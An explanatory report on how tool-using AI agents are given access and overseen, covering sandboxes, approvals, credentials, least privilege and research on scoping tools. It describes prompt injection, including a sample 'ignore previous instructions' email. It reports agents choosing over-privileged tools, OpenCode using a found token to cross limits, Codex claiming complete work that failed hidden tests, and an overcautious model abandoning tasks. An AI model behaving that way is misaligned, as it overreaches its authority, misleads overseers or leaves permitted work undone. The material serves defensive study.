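# Access Scoping and Human Oversight for Tool-Using AI Agents

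## Three patterns of agent access and the oversight each needs

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, picks actions toward a goal and other programs carry them out. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Besides writing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can run commands on a computer, send email, change a customer's record or pay out money. Companies use agents for programming, research, customer service and a growing amount of ordinary office work.

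Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much access it gets and who checks what it does. Access scoping is the choice of tools, data and accounts the agent can use. Human oversight is how people approve, watch, correct and stop it. Restricting access limits the work an agent can do, and checking every action takes up the time the agent was meant to save.

Tool-using AI systems fall into three patterns of access. In a copilot, the AI proposes each step and a person carries it out or accepts it. A scoped agent acts by itself, within a short list of tools, data and limits that someone has set for one job. A broad-access agent also acts by itself, but has nearly as much access as an employee, across many systems. The differences between these patterns result from a few mechanical details of how a language model acts.

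### How a model acts through tool calls

On its own, a language model only produces output, mostly text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of software tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. A tool call is a request by the model to run one of these tools, for example to execute a shell command, query a database or make a payment.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. For example, a retailer's developer might write a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount. The retailer's program sends the model the customer's message and a description of the tool. The model returns a structured request naming the tool, order 5512 and $40. The program pays the refund through the payment system and sends the outcome back to the model as text. The model then produces another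 request or a final answer, and the loop ends when it makes no more requests. According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own", and it never receives the tool's code.

So a check fits naturally between the request and its execution, but the company that deploys the agent can't always put one there. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the retailer's program usually receives the call and its result together, after the tool has run.

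The harness is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a technology report from the United Nations University, describes it as the layer between model output and external action. Liu distinguishes it from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users. Usage varies, even within Anthropic. In a glossary for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic calls the whole product the harness and Claude the model inside it, but in an April 2026 post on trustworthy agents, it uses the word for the instructions and guardrails and counts tools and environment as separate parts. The wider sense is more useful for oversight because the program that runs the tool calls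 can also block them.

The harness also affects performance. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that runs the same tasks with different harnesses around the model, and notes that results on the same task can differ. Any success rate or safety figure for an agent therefore applies to the model and harness together, and may not hold if either changes.

### Where credentials come in

The payment system in the refund example requires a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that identifies the caller. Usually the harness holds the credential and attaches it to the call. The payment system then carries out any request the credential permits, without access to the conversation that led to the request.

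That exchange involves two checks, which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping separate in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether that caller may take a particular action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request because the person it works for never delegated that much. Security researchers have long known a version of this as the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, a customer who can't issue refunds could try to obtain one by writing to an agent that can.

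Developers choose whose credentials an agent uses. In its developer guidance, Microsoft describes two options. With delegated access, the agent acts for a signed-in user and can do no more than that user is allowed to do. With app-only access, the software acts as itself with no user present, for instance in an overnight job. A company can also give the agent its own identity, so that administrators can manage and audit it separately. Microsoft recommends delegated access for data that belongs to a user, and warns developers against using a backend account to bypass the user's permissions.

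Delegated access is a sensible default, but it lets the agent access everything the person can. If an employee can open every customer file, the agent can too.

Surapani and colleagues use a flight booking to show how much a credential leaves out. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The main agent hands the job to a second agent, which charges $847 to the user's stored card, under a limit of $1,500. Existing technology can partly enforce the limit. But the token that reaches the payment service doesn't include the chain of delegation from the user to the second agent, and the review found no standard way to withdraw the payment authority if the user cancels halfway through.

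### What an agent can do, and when it must ask

When people discuss "autonomy", they often conflate access (what the agent is technically able to do) with approval (when it must stop and wait for a person).

*Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's documentation for its programming agent Codex, describes separate settings for a sandbox and an approval policy. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or the network, that limits what an agent can touch regardless of what the model outputs. The approval policy determines when Codex has to ask before it acts. A user can combine a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, which produces a fairly harmless agent that only reads files. A single option, which OpenAI nicknames "yolo" and recommends against, removes both the sandbox and the approvals. Claude Code has the same division. According to Anthropic, permission modes determine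 whether it asks before an action, while the sandbox and other isolation determine what the action can reach.

Other writers use different words for much the same split. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* calls the range of permitted actions "agency" and the freedom from human intervention "autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates the two, and gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but very little agency. Singapore's government addressed both in a framework it launched in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI), lists limits on agents' access to tools and data, and checkpoints that require human approval.

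The distinction matters because the two kinds of control fail in different ways. An access limit works even when nobody is watching. If the agent's account has no way to export the customer list, the agent can't export it, however badly the model has gone wrong. But a limit is no help in deciding individual cases. A $60 refund is the same transaction in the payment system whether or not the customer deserves it, so someone has to read the ticket to tell. Requiring approval can add that judgment, provided the approver reads what is on the screen.

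An instruction to the model belongs in neither category. A developer can write "never refund more than $100" into the agent's instructions, and the model may nearly always follow it. AWS argues that a model has no reliable way to enforce such a limit, and that firm controls belong outside the agent. AWS sells such controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still seems right, because a limit in the payment software holds even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

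In practice the two settings interact. Under Codex's default preset, the agent can freely edit files and run commands inside its working folder, but it must ask before editing anything outside that folder or using the network. Approving one of these requests also grants access, so someone who approves them out of habit gradually loses the sandbox's protection.

Approval can also be more or less detailed. Under per-action approval, a person must allow or deny each proposed action before it runs. A standing rule sets a whole class of actions to allow, ask or never in advance. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. Claude Code's plan mode is between the two, with the agent listing its intended steps and the user editing or approving the plan as a whole.

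### One refund desk, run three ways

Suppose clerks at an online shop handle refund requests. Each customer's message becomes a ticket, and a clerk looks up the order, decides whether to grant a refund, pays it if approved, and replies.

As a copilot, the AI reads the ticket and the order history and drafts a refund of $64 with a polite reply. The clerk checks the draft, corrects it if necessary, and submits it under their own login. If the AI has misread the delivery date, the mistake affects the refund only if the clerk approves it. The AI runs lookups without the clerk's approval, however, so even a copilot's read access needs some thought. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access its task needs. Here that might mean access to only the order on the open ticket.

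As a scoped agent, the AI issues refunds of up to $100 on the tickets assigned to it, and only to the card that paid for the order. No one reviews these refunds before they are paid. The AI has its own account in the payment system, which rejects any refund over $100, and larger claims go to a clerk.

The most damage a single action can now do is pay $100 to someone who wasn't owed it. But if the agent misreads a new returns policy and pays 2,000 bad claims overnight, the shop loses up to $200,000 even though every payment is within the limit. A daily cap in the payment software would fix this case, but limiting cumulative use in general is harder. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism and found none that enforces a limit on cumulative use relative to the task, and only two that even partly address it.

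A broad-access agent has staff-level access to customer records, payments and email. This lets it handle the awkward cases that refund desks often get and that a scoped agent has to hand back, such as a customer whose card has expired or a parcel that a supplier has to trace. It can look up the old address, write to the supplier and pay by another route. But its worst single action might now be emailing the customer file to an outsider, rather than issuing a refund. Access to records and access to email are each ordinary for a clerk, but together they allow customer data to be sent outside the company.

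Overreach and prompt injection are two ways an agent can fail. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. For example, an agent asked to pay a refund might also close the customer's account. In a prompt injection, someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox with instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker.

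A refund desk is easy to target with injection because anyone can write a ticket. Suppose a ticket contains hidden instructions to send out customer data and pay the largest refund possible, and the model follows them every time. The copilot produces a strange draft, which an alert clerk throws away. The scoped agent refunds up to $100 to the card that paid for the order. The agent with broad access can send out the data. Since the model follows the instructions in all three cases, nearly all of the difference in damage comes from access.

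Reviewers also make mistakes, both human reviewers and automated ones, which are separate models that allow or block the agent's actions in a person's place. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Neither rate is very useful without the other. For example, a clerk who accepts every draft has a false-block rate of zero but a miss rate of 100%.

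| | Copilot | Scoped agent | Broad-access agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who executes | The clerk, who accepts or carries out each step | The agent, within fixed limits | The agent, across several systems |
| Whose credentials | The clerk's own login | The agent's own narrow account | A staff-level account, either an employee's or the agent's own |
| Worst single action | A bad refund as large as the clerk's login permits, if the clerk accepts the draft | A bad refund of $100 | The customer file sent to an outsider, or a large payment to the wrong person |
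| Who must authorise the deployment | The manager of the desk, with the owner of the order data | The owner of the payment system, who sets the limits | An executive answerable for every system in reach, with security and privacy staff |
| What review fits | Per-action approval, which the pattern has built in | Standing limits, with sampled review of finished refunds | Approval before irreversible actions, an automated reviewer for the rest, and sampled review on top |
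| What the log must hold | The draft, the clerk's decision and any edits | Each tool call, with its ticket, amount, limit and result | Each tool call in every system, under an identity that separates the agent from staff, with the content that prompted it |

The authorisation row is based on who would bear the loss. The owner of the payment system can reasonably accept a risk of $100 a time, and can lower the limit if it goes badly. No single system's owner can accept the risk of a broad-access agent, because the damage spreads from one system to another. Microsoft already does something like this. *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, an account by the company's IT department, describes restricting less technical staff to tools that retrieve information. Agents for company-wide functions go through the same development reviews and certifications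 as other enterprise software.

Sampled review, which means checking a chosen fraction of an agent's actions or finished work after the fact, makes most sense for the scoped agent. It is tolerable for small refunds because each error costs little and the shop can often recover the money or live without it. An email containing the customer file can't be taken back, so a later check can only establish what went wrong. The broad-access column therefore requires approval before irreversible actions, even though the same agent may take far too many steps in a day for a person to approve each one.

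The log has to show why the agent acted as well as what it did. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* separates logs of what happened (which account called which function, and when) from logs of why it happened, including the prompt the agent received. If the agent uses an employee's login and the harness doesn't mark the action as the agent's, the payment system will record the action under the employee's name.

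### Matters of degree

None of these boundaries is sharp. A scoped agent becomes a broad-access one if its refund limit rises from $100 to $10,000 and it gains an email tool and write access to customer records. Each change probably had a decent reason, and there is no obvious moment when the agent moves from one pattern to the other.

A copilot can also drift through its user's behaviour, without any change in software. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of designs that rely on approval. A clerk who accepts every draft within a second has in effect deployed an agent that runs on the clerk's full login, possibly with no $100 ceiling. With an inattentive clerk, the copilot can do more damage per action than the scoped agent, even though it is on paper the most cautious of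 the three patterns.

One product can run in any of the three ways. Codex is a copilot in its read-only setting, where it answers questions and needs the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. With the default preset, it is a scoped agent that works by itself offline in one folder. With the sandbox and approvals off, it can use whatever the user's account on that machine can use. Claude Code has a similar range of modes. Manual mode requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network access. Another mode automatically accepts file edits in the working folder. Auto mode replaces the human reviewer with an automated one, and bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, though standing rules that forbid an action still apply.

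Defaults matter because many users will never change them. By November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. A programmer who installs the current version and keeps its settings therefore starts with a model instead of a person as the routine reviewer. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". So a product's name is a poor guide to the pattern in use. Microsoft's *Administering and Governing Agents* describes Copilot Studio, which employees can use to build autonomous agents that start on a trigger, even though a copilot ordinarily works alongside a person.

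### Published scales of autonomy

Several organisations have tried to put agents on a numbered scale. AWS's matrix, from November 2025, has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent looks up free times and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2 the agent suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3 the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it without further approval. In Scope 4 the agent acts without a request. It reads in an automatic summary of another meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, then finds a slot and books it.

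The copilot corresponds to Scopes 1 and 2. AWS separates Scope 2 from Scope 3 by whether the system can change anything without a human approving that specific action. If it can, it belongs in Scope 3 or higher. By that test, the refund agent with a $100 limit is outside Scope 2, and a lower limit would not change that.

AWS's higher scopes match these patterns less well. AWS says that agency and autonomy are separate, but its four scopes raise both together, from none to limited to high to full. The scale therefore has no place for a scoped agent, which has low agency and high autonomy. Scope 4 depends mainly on whether the agent starts work by itself, rather than on how much it can reach. AWS allows Scope 3 agents to start from a workflow that people manage, and puts agents that start on predefined conditions in Scope 4. The refund agent starts when a ticket arrives, so it could plausibly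 go in either.

Microsoft's IT department sorts its agents by the tool used to build them. The lowest tier is agents built in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system. They only retrieve information, and Microsoft applies what it calls light governance to them. The highest tier is agents that developers build to automate whole workflows across internal and external channels. These have the highest potential for risk and receive advanced governance. This system tracks access better than AWS's upper scopes do and is easy to administer, but it is still a rough guide to risk. Microsoft explains that a SharePoint agent by default reaches only what its current user can already open, which would include a salary file that someone forgot to protect.

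Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator level is the copilot, a term they also use. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or requests approval for a consequential action, while an observer has activity logs and an off-switch. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and illustrate this by describing a hypothetical research agent at all five levels with the same model, tools and environment.

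Because the tools never change, the scale measures approval but not access. Two refund agents that pass any claim above $100 to a clerk would both be rated at the approver level, even if one has only a narrow payment account and the other can also access customer records and the email system.

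## How access is narrowed, and how well the limits hold

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers. One was least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, and most advice on agents still begins there. The rule makes sense even if nobody has bad intentions, because programs contain mistakes. A program that can reach very little can't do much harm, whether it makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it.

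Agents are easy to trick because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. This exposes them to the confused deputy problem, in which they use their authority for the wrong person. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

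Under least privilege this agent would have had no way to make a payment, since summarising invoices doesn't require one. But the rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. An agent's task depends on what the user types. In their example, a user asks for a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. By then it has also read text that other people put on the page. So the right permissions change from one request to the next, and whatever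 works them out may be relying on untrusted text.

Most companies don't try to narrow their agents' access. According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an enterprise agent typically gets a fixed set of credentials at set-up, covering every tool its role might need. Noyan argues for narrowing that set because nobody can misuse a credential the agent doesn't have, regardless of the model's reasoning.

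### Five levels at which to cut access

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a deployer can apply least privilege: the tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, the arguments (the values the model fills in, such as an amount), the data the tools return, and the authority passed to sub-agents.

Hiding tools is the bluntest way to narrow an agent's access. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that if the agent can see those tools while it reads an attacker's message, the only defence is the model's refusal to use them. Their filter labels each tool by risk and hides the riskier ones until the current step toward the goal requires them and a trusted source, such as a confirmation from the user, has authorised their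 use. A tool for sending mail can therefore stay hidden while the agent reads, even if the agent will need it later in the job.

On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the filter eliminated injected calls to hidden high-risk tools, and agents still completed the tasks that required those tools. Tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. But when the researchers let injected text forge the confirmation, the defence failed. The filter also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once the agent has legitimate access to it.

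That gap matters for refunds, where an agent can use the right tool but cause harm through the amount or recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The audited frameworks let developers choose which tools the model gets, but by default they don't check whether each call is authorised, so arguments such as a refund's amount and recipient go unchecked.

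Limiting the data a tool returns protects privacy, because the tool can remove sensitive fields before they reach the model. It can also make prompt injection harder. In *AgentSys* (2026), the main agent must declare which fields it will accept, and their types, before it receives a tool's output. A web page can't easily return a paragraph of instructions if the declared fields are a price and a date, but it can still put instructions in a text field.

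Sub-agents need limits because a main agent often hands over part of a job with more authority than that part requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a control program for coding agents that limits authority for the whole task. It sets the limit before the agent reads any files or tool output, so text planted in a file cannot raise it. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it proposes how much authority to pass on, and the sub-agent's authority cannot exceed that limit.

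Even careful limits on each tool leave a problem that Surapani and colleagues call aggregation. An assistant with legitimate access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts can infer relationships that none of those sources reveals alone. Their review describes possible remedies, such as tracking where each piece of information came from, but no settled answer.

### Issuing and withdrawing credentials

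Written limits on an agent's access take effect only if the agent's credential matches them. If the agent has its own identity instead of a user's, a company can limit or disable it without affecting any employee's access. A payment system then needs other evidence of who the agent is working for.

Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing authority only when a specific action needs it. For a refund, that would work roughly as follows:

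1. When the agent starts, its program proves its identity to the company's login system. This proof doesn't permit any refund.
2. The model proposes a call, for example a $40 refund on order 5512.
3. A policy check compares the proposal with the open ticket, the agent's limits and the job that someone assigned to it.
4. If they match, the login system issues a token (a temporary digital pass) that covers this refund and lasts a few minutes.
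5. The payment system checks the token and pays.
6. The token expires, or the company revokes it early.

Keeping the start-up proof separate from the permission to act matters because the start-up credential would otherwise become a master key.

Most access tokens in use are coarse. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's account at another service, expresses permissions as scopes. A scope such as "email.send" lets the agent send mail but doesn't limit the recipient, content or task. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). This helps, but even a minimal scope may cover every message in a mailbox.

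Revoking an agent's access is harder than revoking a departing employee's. Surapani and colleagues list a finished task, a changed prompt, a leaked credential and a detected injection among the events that should trigger revocation. An expiry time only partly solves the problem, since a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. An agent's access can also grow without anyone issuing a new credential. If a company approves an agent to read calendars and someone later connects an email tool, the agent can do much more than the company agreed to. The review recommends a fresh approval whenever the tools change. It also warns against asking for approval too often, because people then start choosing "remember my approval".

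### A written policy for the refund agent

The refund agent that pays up to $100 by itself is simple enough to write a full policy for. The figures below are illustrative.

| Subject | Rule | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, and the payments manager is its named owner | Login system |
| Tools | Read the open ticket, read its order, issue a refund, reply to the customer, hand over to a clerk | Harness |
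| Timing | The refund tool appears only after the agent has read the order | Harness |
| Order | The refund must be for the order on the open ticket | Harness |
| Amount | At most $100, and never more than the customer paid minus earlier refunds | Payment system |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | Payment system |
| Replies | Only to the email address on the order | Email tool |
| Data returned | Items, price, delivery date and refund history, but no card number, home address or other orders | Order system |
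| Sub-agents | None | Harness |
| Token | Covers one ticket, lasts 15 minutes and ends when the ticket closes | Login system |
| Totals | One refund per ticket and $3,000 a day, after which a clerk takes over | Payment system |
| Anything else | Refuse and log | Every system above |

The best way to enforce the recipient rule is to give the refund tool no field for a card number. The payment system looks up the card itself, so the model can't enter a different one even if a ticket contains malicious instructions. The one-refund-per-ticket rule also protects against duplicate payments if the agent retries after a network error.

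The limit on the daily total reduces the worst-case loss the most. On a night of 2,000 bad refunds, it cuts the loss from $200,000 to $3,000. However, honest customers will have to wait for a clerk on a busy day, such as after a product recall.

The checks are in different places because no single system has all the information. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check, from beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. A check closer to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one closer to the service, which often has access only to the caller's credential. For example, the payment system can enforce the $100 limit whatever the harness does, but it probably has no record of which ticket is open.

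Under this policy, a customer who lies convincingly or hides instructions in their own ticket can still get up to $100 back on something they really bought. Limits on tools or arguments can't prevent this, because an honest claim produces the same tool call.

### OpenAI's limits on its own agents

Programming agents are harder to confine because their main tool is often a command line that can run almost anything. OpenAI (2026) described in a May post how it limits Codex inside the company, and published parts of the configuration.

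Codex can write to its working folder and to a development folder that OpenAI adds for its engineers. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, the operating system enforces this limit through the built-in Seatbelt framework on a Mac and a program named bubblewrap on Linux. The limit also applies to any command that Codex starts. If Codex runs a test script that tries to write somewhere else, the operating system blocks the write.

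Network access goes through a proxy, a program that passes on or refuses each connection. In the printed example, the proxy automatically allows OpenAI's sites and a Microsoft login page, and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar sites require approval. Codex can also fetch web pages only from OpenAI's stored copies.

Command rules cover work that has to happen outside the sandbox. Each rule matches the opening words of a command. OpenAI lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, and lets it inspect servers with `kubectl`, a tool for managing them. OpenAI can also block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. The printed example allows every command that starts with `kubectl get`, including `kubectl get secrets`, which can retrieve stored passwords if the engineer's account may read them and no stricter rule applies. Users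 can also write their own rules, and an overly broad one can remove much of the protection.

Administrators impose some settings as requirements that users can't override. OpenAI's requirements allow only two sandbox modes, one that is read-only and one that permits writing in the workspace, so an engineer can't turn the sandbox off. The network policy is also a requirement. The writable folders are listed in the ordinary settings file, so they seem to be more like a default.

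OpenAI is describing its own practice here, and it gives no figures for how many actions the limits blocked or how much work they interrupted. The setup is still a useful example because each limit holds regardless of the model's output. However, a sandbox can't judge the purpose of an action. Surapani and colleagues note that it may stop a command that wipes the disk, but can't determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email.

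### A rules file against a filter

Many teams instead put a text file of rules at the top of a code repository (the folder that holds a project) and expect the agent to follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is a weak basis for security because a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows the other 1%, and an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces unauthorised proposals, and recommend it as a first filter, followed by a firm check.

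In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, wrote a 278-word rules file and tested it on four coding agents. The agents did a series of small programming jobs with their permission prompts off. Claude Code worked through 20 repositories, while Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which ran a DeepSeek model, worked through 12 each. Dhuri scored the code with hidden tests and compared the results with those from using no file and from using a neutral file of about the same length.

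Three of the agents also worked on tasks with a built-in temptation. In one, a service refused a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. Others included a destructive administrator's shortcut, an instruction to send an access token to a planted address, and advice to install an invented software package. In all of these except the package task, Dhuri placed a filter in front of the simulated service. The filter compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a model.

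Agents rarely tried to cross the limits. In 90 runs behind the filter, there were five attempts, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five, and the filter blocked all 11 requests involved. In 45 runs with the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in seven runs, though the service refused three of them.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the versions with no file and with the rules file ran only behind the filter, so the experiment can't show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a crossing. The filter's perfect record is also less impressive because Dhuri had built the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance. The rules file may have helped somewhat. In all five relevant runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found, whereas with the file the token never reached the service. Five runs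 are too few to confirm that the file made the difference.

The clearer result is a side effect of the file's rules. Under one rule, agents had to require a unique key on any request that might repeat, so that a payment couldn't go through twice. Under another, they had to do exactly what each task asked. Codex required keys even in tasks that didn't mention them, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri acknowledges that Codex's reading was defensible and that better wording might have avoided the problem. Unlike a filter, though, a sentence in a file evidently doesn't have the same effect on every agent.

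### When a model picks a more powerful tool than it needs

Within any set of limits, the agent still chooses among the tools it has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. It used 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, three of them ordinary and three with more power than the task required. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the normal personnel form, with its checks and notifications, or bypass them by writing directly to the database.

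Any of the six tools could complete the task alone. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing the powerful tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones were inadequate. Yang and colleagues also made ordinary tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

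Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the spread in rates is more informative than any single rate.

Most choices of a powerful tool came after an ordinary tool had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The benchmark therefore measures behaviour when tools are unreliable, and its rates would be too high for a system whose tools normally work.

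General safety training didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. These results are plausible because changing an employee's manager, for example, isn't harmful. Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool worked better, although the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this behaviour worked best. Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%, and its scores on general tests changed little. Only a company that can train its model has this option.

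### Labelling each tool with its power

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on all 544 scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with no label, with Yang and colleagues' instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, and with the label and instruction together. As a control, they also tried an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time.

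In this experiment, the first call to each ordinary tool always failed and a second call always worked, so an agent could finish every task safely by trying again. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of scenarios. "Early" means the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones, the same definition Yang and colleagues used. "Safe" means it finished the task without using any powerful tool.

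| Model | Early, no help | Early, label | Early, instruction | Early, both | Safe, no help | Safe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
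| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Labels clearly reduced early use of powerful tools, while the irrelevant label didn't. But on most models the label alone mainly delayed use of the powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With neither labels nor the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and got three errors before using the same powerful tool, so this no longer counted as early use. With both the label and the instruction, it tried the first tool again, and that worked. The instruction advised retrying at the same level, which probably explains much of the difference.

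Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It almost never used a powerful tool, but with no help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That might be right for a payment system, but someone then has to do the work. Other models completed fewer tasks with the added caution. The label and instruction together reduced completion by about five points on both Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. On Llama-3.1-8B, labels alone reduced it from 82.0% to 45.2%, mostly because the model began calling tools that didn't exist.

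The labels still worked on two small models when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, so a company could use imperfect labels as long as it kept attackers from editing them. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforcement, which seems right because even with both kinds of help, most of these models finished fewer than a third of the tasks safely.

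### Policies that change during a task

A fixed policy suits a refund desk because its tickets are all similar. A general assistant needs different permissions for each request, and nobody will write them by hand. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy and ordinary software enforce it.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, so the model that writes the policy proposes rules that would let the agent read recent mail and post on Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one didn't. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically,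 but someone or something has to approve a change that adds any. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send mail, the agent can't use that permission until it is approved.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of agents under attack. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents were as useful with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes required approval, which means far fewer approvals than if every action needed one.

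How much work Progent requires depends on the approver. Shi and colleagues allow each expansion of the agent's permissions to be denied automatically, granted automatically, or decided by a human. In the to-do example, automatic denial would prevent the agent from reading the mail or posting the summary, so the task would fail. Automatic approval would let a fooled model give itself permission to send mail. Progent greatly reduces the number of decisions, but the few that remain are the difficult ones.

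*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two further limits of Progent. It checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an attack that makes the agent give its user a false answer, and its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. The paper also warns that malicious tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy. Progent's approval step guards against this unless the approver grants every expansion automatically.

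*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that online services already define. It is designed to avoid both hand-written policies, which require expertise, and a language model in the enforcement step. It arranges a service's OAuth scopes into a hierarchy in which broader scopes contain narrower ones, then calculates a low-privilege set for the task. There isn't always a single least-privilege set, because some permissions, such as reading a whole mailbox and editing one calendar, don't contain one another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope resolves such cases by assigning weights to permissions and minimising the total, without discussing whether the answer is unique. Someone still has to choose the weights, which partly means judging which harm the company would rather risk.

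### Does narrow access make agents useless?

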